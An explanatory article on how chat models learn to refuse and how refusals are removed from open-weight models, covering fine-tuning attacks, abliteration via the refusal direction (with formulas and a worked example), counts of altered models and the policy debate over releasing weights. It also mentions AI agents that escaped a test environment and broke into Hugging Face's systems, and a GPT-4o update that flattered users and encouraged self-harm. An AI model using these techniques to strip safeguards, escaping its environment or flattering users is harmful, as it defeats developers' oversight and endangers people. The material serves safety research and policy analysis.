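# Removing refusals from open-weight language models, and extracting behaviour from models behind an API

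## How chat models learn to refuse, and what different kinds of access allow

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are examples. An API-only model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests through an application programming interface (API) and read its responses. Developers of both kinds usually train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon.

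A person who has a model's weights can alter the model until it stops refusing. A person with only query access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs, cannot change the model. But with enough of its answers, they can train a second model to behave in much the same way, which researchers call distillation. People disagree about how worrying either possibility is, and the disagreement depends a good deal on what refusal consists of inside a model.

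### Tokens, weights and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fairly large model, gpt-oss-120b, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and 116.8 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The weights fill a 60.8 GiB file, and the model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many personal computers have.

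Activations are the numbers a model computes from its weights and a particular input each time it runs. Tampering is any change to weights or activations that undoes a model's safeguards. A change to the activations lasts for one run unless someone repeats it, while a change to the weights stays in the model file and every copy made from it.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation step by step. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of 2,880 numbers in the case of gpt-oss. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something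 and adds the result, so that the vector after layer *l* is

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + Attentionˡ + MLPˡ

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

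Much of the research on refusal relies on the fact that each block adds its output to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can trace the final logits back to individual blocks. They can also add vectors to the stream, or subtract them, and see how the output changes.

### How training produces a refusal

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on a far smaller set of examples of how a chat model should respond.

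*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method for teaching a model to refuse, which is to fine-tune it (train it further) on harmful queries paired with refusals. Each pair adjusts the weights slightly so that an opening like "I can't help with that" becomes more likely after a similar request. Nothing in this method deletes what the model learned about the subject of the request in pretraining. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a more elaborate version called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

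Teaching by example has a known side effect called over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless questions. Xue and colleagues find that models learn "refusal triggers", cues in the training queries that set off a refusal, and that many of these cues are harmless. For example, a model might refuse a question about how to kill the lights in a room because "kill" also appears in harmful requests.

Refusal seems to occupy a small part of the network. *SafeEvo* (2026) isolates circuits, sets of connected components, that hold under 1% of a model's parameters and still refuse every unseen harmful query when run alone. With the circuit disabled, the rest of the model refused nothing. The second result is stronger evidence, since a circuit that refused everything would also score 100% on harmful queries. In the same tests, models fresh from pretraining already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful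 queries, so safety training may strengthen a tendency more than create one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) similarly traced refusal to one direction in activation space, called the refusal direction.

Not every model refuses by the same mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse using ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all the models. No method could spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserve general ability and keep refusals correctable by small edits at the same time.

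Refusals also depend partly on the chat format. Chat software wraps each user message in special markers that the user never sees. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) left out the markers that follow the message but kept the requests the same. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

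### Refusing, recognising harm, and lacking the knowledge

A refusal by itself doesn't show whether the model could have answered, or even whether anything inside it marked the request as harmful. People often confuse refusing a request, being unable to answer it and recognising it as harmful, but experiments can distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues examined the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it. The most informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, the answered harmful requests mostly clustered with other harmful requests, and the refused harmless ones with other harmless requests. At the last marker, the grouping had reversed and matched whether the model was about to refuse. This suggests that an over-refusing model's activations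 often correctly indicate that a request is harmless, even though the model refuses it.

They then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals affect the model differently. For each signal, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations of the two groups being compared. They then took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions carry different information.

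The most important result for open weights comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept harmful requests they had not seen, but the internal harmfulness score of those requests hardly changed. The researchers call this score the model's "belief", though it measures how closely a request's activations resemble those of known harmful requests. Even with these limits, the result shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

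Whether a model refuses a question is also separate from whether it knows the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models were given each question both with its answer options and as an open question without them. They refused a substantial share of the open questions, Qwen fewer than Llama, and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same regardless of how often the models refused the open version. Llama, for example, picked the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused.

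The timing inside the model suggests that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. On open questions, the probability of a refusing first word rises gradually from about layer 11, but on multiple-choice questions Llama selects a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never builds up. Disabling the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters raised the probability of a refusing first word from under 1% to about 5% on multiple-choice versions of questions Llama usually refuses in open form. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Five per cent is far too low to restore the refusal, and the effect in Qwen was weaker, so competition from the answer letter is probably only part of the explanation. A correct letter is also limited evidence of what a model can do, because picking the right option out of four is much easier than writing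 a correct answer unaided, let alone a procedure that works.

Some refusals occur because the model lacks something it needs, such as access to live data or enough detail in the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for eleven categories of refusal. It finds that refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals over missing capability or detail, although the wording may be identical in all of them.

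Removing a model's refusals does not give it new knowledge. The altered model will answer from what it learned in pretraining, and where it learned nothing, it may give fluent but wrong answers. A developer who wants to keep knowledge out of a model has to change the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for hazardous biosecurity material and, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in the training mix.

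### What each kind of access allows

Security researchers grade access by how much of a system a person can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs and study the outputs, white-box access as full access to weights and activations with the ability to fine-tune, and grey-box access as anything in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being able to examine every component as well.

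| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The input | Log and review requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit rates, patch or replace the model, close accounts |
| Text with token probabilities | Also the probabilities, or the logits, of possible next tokens | The input | All of the above, and stop returning the probabilities |
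| Fine-tuning through an API | Answers of the customised model; normally not its weights | The model's behaviour, by training on the user's own data within the options on offer | All of the above, and screen the training data, test the customised model or delete it |
| Full weights | Weights, activations, gradients and logits | Anything, including whatever surrounds the model | Publish a newer version or stop distributing the old one; existing copies are out of reach |

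Only some of the rows can be ranked by strength. Full weights are strictly stronger than token probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. Probabilities are in turn strictly stronger than text, because they can be used to generate it. Fine-tuning access has no clear place in this order, since it lets a user change the model but may reveal less than probabilities do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts both fine-tuning and probabilities under grey-box access.

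Token probabilities let a tester estimate how often a model would give some answer without sampling it hundreds of times. They may also reveal design details that the provider keeps secret. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the width of the hidden layers, which OpenAI published for gpt-oss as 2,880.

Fine-tuning through an API gives the user some control over the weights while the provider keeps the file. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) points out that the user has only the options the provider offers, such as training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Someone who holds the full weights can use any training method. The provider's restrictions don't rule out tampering, however, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the published demonstrations of it used fine-tuning APIs.

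A provider can also let outsiders run almost any analysis on a model without letting them copy it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this de facto white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues favour interfaces of this sort for outside evaluators. In principle, then, outsiders can examine a model's internals while the provider keeps control of it, whereas anyone who downloads the weights also escapes that control.

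### Why filters stay behind when the weights leave

Much of what protects a hosted model is outside the model. A typical service runs one classifier on the incoming request and another on the outgoing answer, and blocks whatever either flags. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending open weights, adds rate limits, monitoring and revocable access to the list. All of these work because every request has to pass through the provider's servers.

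The weights file contains none of this machinery. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and an honest business that builds on the model may want to use it, but whoever runs the model can turn the filter off by not calling it. Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told businesses that they would in some cases need to build their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A company that serves an open-weight model through its own API can filter as strictly as it likes, but those filters apply only to its own customers.

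Zhao and colleagues built a filter from the harmfulness signal in the model's own activations. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasive rewording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained for screening. Fine-tuning barely disturbs the signal, so the filter should keep working after someone has trained the refusals away. But whoever runs the model still has to use the filter, and a person who has just removed the refusals has no reason to do so.

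Hosted and open-weight models also differ in how they can be withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote and which no one can recall. Taking a model off the main download sites still helps, because it makes the model harder to find. The gpt-oss usage policy also still applies, but OpenAI has no logs of private use to check for breaches.

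### Measuring whether an attack worked

Most studies of attacks on refusal report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfilled, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model that reads the request and the answer.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from prompting attacks to show that success rates from different studies are often not comparable. In one published comparison, a method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times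 each at a high randomness setting. They counted a request as a success if any of its 50 answers complied, and got a success rate of 0.83. Some requests in that test set were hardly harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. If α is the true share of successes, the expected rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

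so two models with the same α can get different scores when the judge errs differently on each. In a worked example, both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.46.

A clumsy edit to a model's weights can damage the model as well as its refusals. Brugere and colleagues point out that harm classifiers count gibberish and off-topic replies as safe. A model wrecked by an attack can therefore appear to have resisted it, unless someone also checks whether its answers make sense.

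## Four views on releasing model weights

Few people in the debate over open-weight models claim that the safeguards inside them are secure, and the dispute is over what follows from that. Even Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes US government restrictions on such models, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

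Some people conclude that developers should judge a release by what the model can do with its refusals removed. Others hope to make removal so difficult that few people will manage it. Advocates of openness argue that its benefits outweigh the added risk, while some of their critics would keep the most capable models behind an API. The positions overlap a good deal. Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, and in October they jointly warned businesses that using open-weight models may require them to supply their own safeguards.

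### Assume that people will remove the safeguards

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a published model's refusals are poor evidence about the harm it could do. Its developer would learn more by removing the refusals before release and testing what the altered model can do.

OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it. Meta also assesses its open models' capabilities before release, according to a person close to the company, and withholds any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless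 it finds sufficient mitigations. It is unclear from that account whether Meta tests the models with their refusals removed.

For businesses, the same premise means treating a downloaded model as a component without guarantees. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, who point out that someone may have altered a model before a business downloads it. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test behaviour, because testing can't establish where a file came from.

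Removing refusals used to take some expertise. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security firm, tested how much expertise it takes now. The newspaper's report also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used a free tool that automates abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that its layers can no longer add anything to the residual stream along the refusal direction. The tool removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. In the tests, altered models responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

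The report doesn't state the success rate, the number of requests, or whether anyone checked the technical answers for accuracy. It is therefore good evidence that refusals can be removed quickly, but much weaker evidence of how useful the altered models would be to a criminal. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch.

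Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, made a similar point to NPR in a story that WXXI News published as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. He said that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice tests models for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the Financial Times's own ten-minute result supports his claim that removal is easy.

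### How many altered models there are

Published counts of altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, range from about 3,500 to over 12,000. Alice (2026) counted models with the tag "abliterated", a label that uploaders choose. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure for three such tags. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research firm 10a Labs searched more widely and had GPT-5 sort the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses records of which models and datasets each model came from to infer which ones lack safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studies how people modify and redistribute models.

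| Source | What they counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, on WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Alice | Models with the tag "abliterated" | April 2026 | Over 4,800 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three tags for removed safeguards | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | Original models whose makers deliberately removed safeguards | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
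| 10a Labs | The originals plus compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets | Same period | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories in a study of safety-modified models | Published October 2025 | 8,608 |
| The tool's author, in The Irish Times | Models made with his tool, by his own account | May 2026 | Over 3,500 |

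Copies account for much of the spread. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original, and three accounts had uploaded 52% of them. The number of originals is the better measure of how many times people have removed a model's refusals. Counting the copies too is more useful for judging how hard it would be to take the altered models down.

The count also depends on the search method. Counting by tag misses altered models whose uploaders call them something else, while a broad search also picks up irrelevant repositories. 10a Labs collected 17,727 repositories, and its classifier rejected about 30% of them as irrelevant.

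Lin and colleagues also used a wider definition than the others. Their total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which never had safeguards to remove and, with over 19 million downloads, is by far the most popular example they mention. Their figures show how many unguarded models are in circulation, but are weak evidence of demand for altered ones.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that people had made over 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He did not say how he arrived at either figure. The first is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' count unless he included copies. The firm's monthly rates imply that people had made roughly 800 originals with the tool by early March, or about 2,800 models including copies at the average rate. His download figure is also far above Alice's for April, which was over 3.5 million for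 all models tagged "abliterated", whichever tool their makers had used. Different tags and sites and an extra month may account for some of the gap. One person can download a model many times, so neither download figure shows how many people use these models.

The growth in altered models is easier to establish than their total number. According to 10a Labs, producers released about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new original models in early 2026. That leaves around 155 a month made in other ways, so the tool probably wasn't the only cause of the increase.

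There is less evidence about what people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the tool existed, around the time altered models became easier to install. About 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop and much less capable than the best open-weight models. If a release should be judged by what the altered model can do, many small altered models may matter less than a single very capable one.

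### Make removal expensive

Casper and colleagues accept that safeguards are weak, but think a practical defence can still aim to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A safeguard that a well-funded team can break may still stop someone who has only a laptop and a few hours.

The recent growth in altered models is some evidence for this view. When a tool made removal much easier, the number of people who had published an altered model rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 within months, by 10a Labs' count. If the easier method drew those people in, making removal harder should deter some of them. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that stripping out safety features once took a more informed and persistent person than it does today.

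Özcan and colleagues want more investment in tamper-resistant designs and in unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose selected knowledge. They acknowledge criticism that such methods weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but consider it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". They don't expect technical safeguards to be enough, and also call for shared standards on when a model is safe to release openly and for societies to prepare better for misuse.

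Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, also makes misuse harder, because an attacker has to teach the model what is missing. Ethayarajh doubts that this makes a model safe, because a model that has never seen such material may fail to recognise when someone is using it for harm. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of the July letter, thinks some technical methods may be promising, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training.

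Redistribution is a serious problem for this approach, because only one person has to pay to break the safeguard. If that costs $10,000, everyone else can then download the altered model for free. Deleting the original upload doesn't help much once other accounts and sites hold copies. A costly safeguard therefore works best if the people who can afford to break it don't share the result, or if the sites that host models take altered versions down.

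Hosting sites might be able to help limit access to altered models. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering altered models to everybody. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down one model marketed for offensive hacking but left others like it online. Andy Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether the platform should allow abliterated models.

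A workable defence could also change which models developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under these tiers, a model that kept its safeguards under attack could qualify for wider release than an equally capable model whose safeguards an attacker could remove in ten minutes.

### Weigh the added risk against the gains

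Most things that a language model can help with, people can also do by some other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the proper measure of an open model's danger is therefore its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as search engines and closed models. Written out, it is

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

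and the second term is rarely zero. An altered model that repeats what is in a public library adds little, however alarming its answers look. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took the same approach in its 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict the models then available.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss when it compared the maliciously fine-tuned model with others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that every new open model raises the baseline for this comparison, so a long series of releases could each pass the test by adding only a little risk, but together add a lot. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without publishing comparable evaluations.

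Measuring every release against a fixed date would avoid the problem of accumulation. But it would lead a developer to withhold a model when an equivalent is already available, which would give up the model's benefits and prevent almost no harm. A marginal-risk test makes sense for a single developer's decision but is much less suited to deciding how dangerous open models as a whole should be allowed to become.

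On the side of the gains, Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. Open weights also offer privacy and control, because a company can run a model on its own machines and keep its data there. The savings can be large. Revolut, a European digital bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

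The signatories of the July letter especially emphasise defence. When attackers use advanced AI, they argue, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't access sufficiently capable closed ones. This is one incident, described by an outsider, but it shows how restrictions on the best models can put a defender at a disadvantage.

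The signatories also deny that closed models are safe by default. They argue that outsiders may not notice when a closed model goes wrong, that thieves may break into its developer's systems, and that a few providers become single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure, and that US rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that the danger government restriction poses to innovation and liberty is greater than the security risk.

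Weidmann defends both open weights in general and models with their refusals removed. He sees AI models as tools, like search engines, and objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". Some people who study the dangers also see legitimate uses for altered models. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

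The signatories' comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Publishing source code improves security because many people look for flaws and users install the fixes. With open weights, someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old version. The argument that openness improves security is therefore stronger for flaws that put a model's users at risk than for misuse by those users.

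A company can also support open weights without approving of everything people do to them. The security company CrowdStrike was among the letter's first 25 signatories. In November its chief executive, George Kurtz, warned that near-frontier ability was available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails", and called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

### Keep the most capable models behind an API

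In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July 2026, Amodei argued that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because they are very hard to guard or monitor and because no one can withdraw them. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said more bluntly that they carry "more risk by definition".

People misuse hosted models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a September 2026 revelation that people had used Claude, Anthropic's model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A provider can look for such use and stop it, but no one can do this for a model on a private computer. On this view, much of the danger comes from the privacy that advocates of open weights value.

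Amodei disagrees with the July letter mainly about who gains more from wide access. He suspects that attackers have the advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment takes years. Giving both sides the same model would then still leave attackers ahead. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and wants developers to settle the question by testing models before release.

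Holding weights back also gives defenders time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. During that gap, companies with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have an open model that can exploit them. They may not have long. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions.

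Amodei nevertheless writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that whether open ones pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". If an open-weight model could fail a test that a hosted one would pass, some models would in effect be limited to API-only release, but only after someone had examined the evidence.

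The leading companies' actions are closer to the strong form of this view than their statements are. Google and OpenAI joined the July letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Yet all three depend on selling access to closed models. Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business, which Amodei denies. Many of the signatories also have money at stake because they build open models, host them or sell the hardware that runs them.

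Keeping weights private does not affect the models that other developers publish. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Hosting a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. Competitors can still distil a hosted model.

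### The facts that would help decide between them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy matters or how far to trust a few large companies. But each view also depends on facts that researchers can investigate, beginning with how a model stores refusal. If refusal lies along one direction in the activations, a small edit can remove it with little effect on the model's other behaviour. If refusal in newer models is spread across many components, or tied to abilities that users want to keep, removing it should take more effort and do more damage, which would support those who hope to make removal difficult.

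Removing refusals takes an attacker time and money, and it can also harm the model. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes abliteration at frontier scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance. The Financial Times's ten-minute result doesn't contradict this, since a model can lose its refusals quickly and still become less capable. If the damage is usually large, a developer who tests only the original model will overestimate how capable the attacker's version is. If the damage is small, or further training can repair it, the altered model is about as dangerous as the original would be without its safeguards.

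Whether defences hold depends on the attacker. Resistance to a small fine-tuning run on one computer would stop many casual users, but it wouldn't justify releasing a model that could help a well-funded group cause mass casualties. People who expect safeguards to fail and people who hope to make them hard to remove could agree on every test result and still disagree about a release if they have different attackers in mind.

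Those who would keep weights private have the most reason to care how much of a model's behaviour can be extracted through its API. Amodei himself says that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, and those developers publish their weights, keeping the original model behind an API only delays the spread of its abilities by months.

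## How removing one direction from the activations removes refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Andy Arditi and six colleagues removed one direction from the residual stream of each of 13 chat models. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those requests.

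An April 2024 preview of the work, posted under nearly the same title, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, recounts that the researchers first searched for a circuit of neurons and attention heads that produces refusals. They found the rough outlines of one but learned little from it. (*SafeEvo* later had more success with circuits.) So they tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate signal, and that this signal makes the model refuse regardless of the topic. If that is right, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

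### Finding the direction

The method is called difference in means. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran the model on each and recorded the residual stream at the chat markers that follow the user's message, just before the reply begins. They then averaged the vectors for the harmful instructions, averaged those for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

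d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The vector d runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing d by its length gives r, a unit vector (length 1) in the same direction. The researchers computed a candidate r at every layer and marker position, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one. They kept all of these instructions separate from the ones used in later tests.

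This procedure doesn't train the model, and it needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. It works because averaging cancels most of what is specific to each request, such as its topic or length, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common.

However, they are all about unpleasant subjects, the model may recognise them as harmful, and the model is about to refuse them. The subtraction can't separate these properties. Zhao and colleagues' results at the last marker suggest that a direction computed there reflects refusal more than harm. The preview uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and allows that the direction may represent "harm", "danger" or something that people have no word for.

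The researchers also applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without being told which group each point belongs to. In Gemma 7B, that direction alone separated harmful from harmless instructions from partway through the network, and after a certain layer it was identical to the difference in means. This is evidence that the difference is large and real. But the researchers chose half the instructions to be harmful and half to be harmless, so it isn't surprising that the instructions varied mainly in harmfulness.

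### Removing it and adding it

How far an activation vector h points along r is a single number, the dot product r·h. To compute it, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Removal subtracts that much of r from h:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The new vector h′ has no component along r, because r·h′ = r·h − (r·h)(r·r) = 0 when r is a unit vector. The components perpendicular to r don't change. The residual stream of gpt-oss has 2,880 dimensions, so removing one would leave 2,879.

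Researchers call this operation directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every token position and after every attention block and MLP, using the same r throughout. If they removed the direction only once, a later attention block or MLP could add it back.

The reverse test adds the whole difference vector, at its original length, to the activations for a harmless request:

h′ = h + d

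They add d at every token position but at only one layer. On average, this moves harmless activations to where the harmful ones were. The preview instead set the component along r to its average value on harmful requests. That gives every request the same component along r, whereas adding d keeps the original differences between requests.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average activation was (5, 4) on harmful requests and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = d/5 = (0.6, 0.8).

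The harmful mean has a component along r of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. Subtracting 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 4.96) leaves (1.28, −0.96). The harmless mean has a component of 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) also leaves (1.28, −0.96). The table adds two invented requests, one harmful and one harmless.

| Activation | Before removal | Component along r | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
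| Harmful mean | (5, 4) | 6.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Harmless mean | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| One harmful request | (6, 3) | 6.0 | (2.4, −1.8) |
| One harmless request | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |

The two means are now the same point, so any part of the model that relied on r to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones can no longer do so. The activations for individual requests still differ, but only in directions perpendicular to r. This is why a model can stop refusing and still respond to what the user asked.

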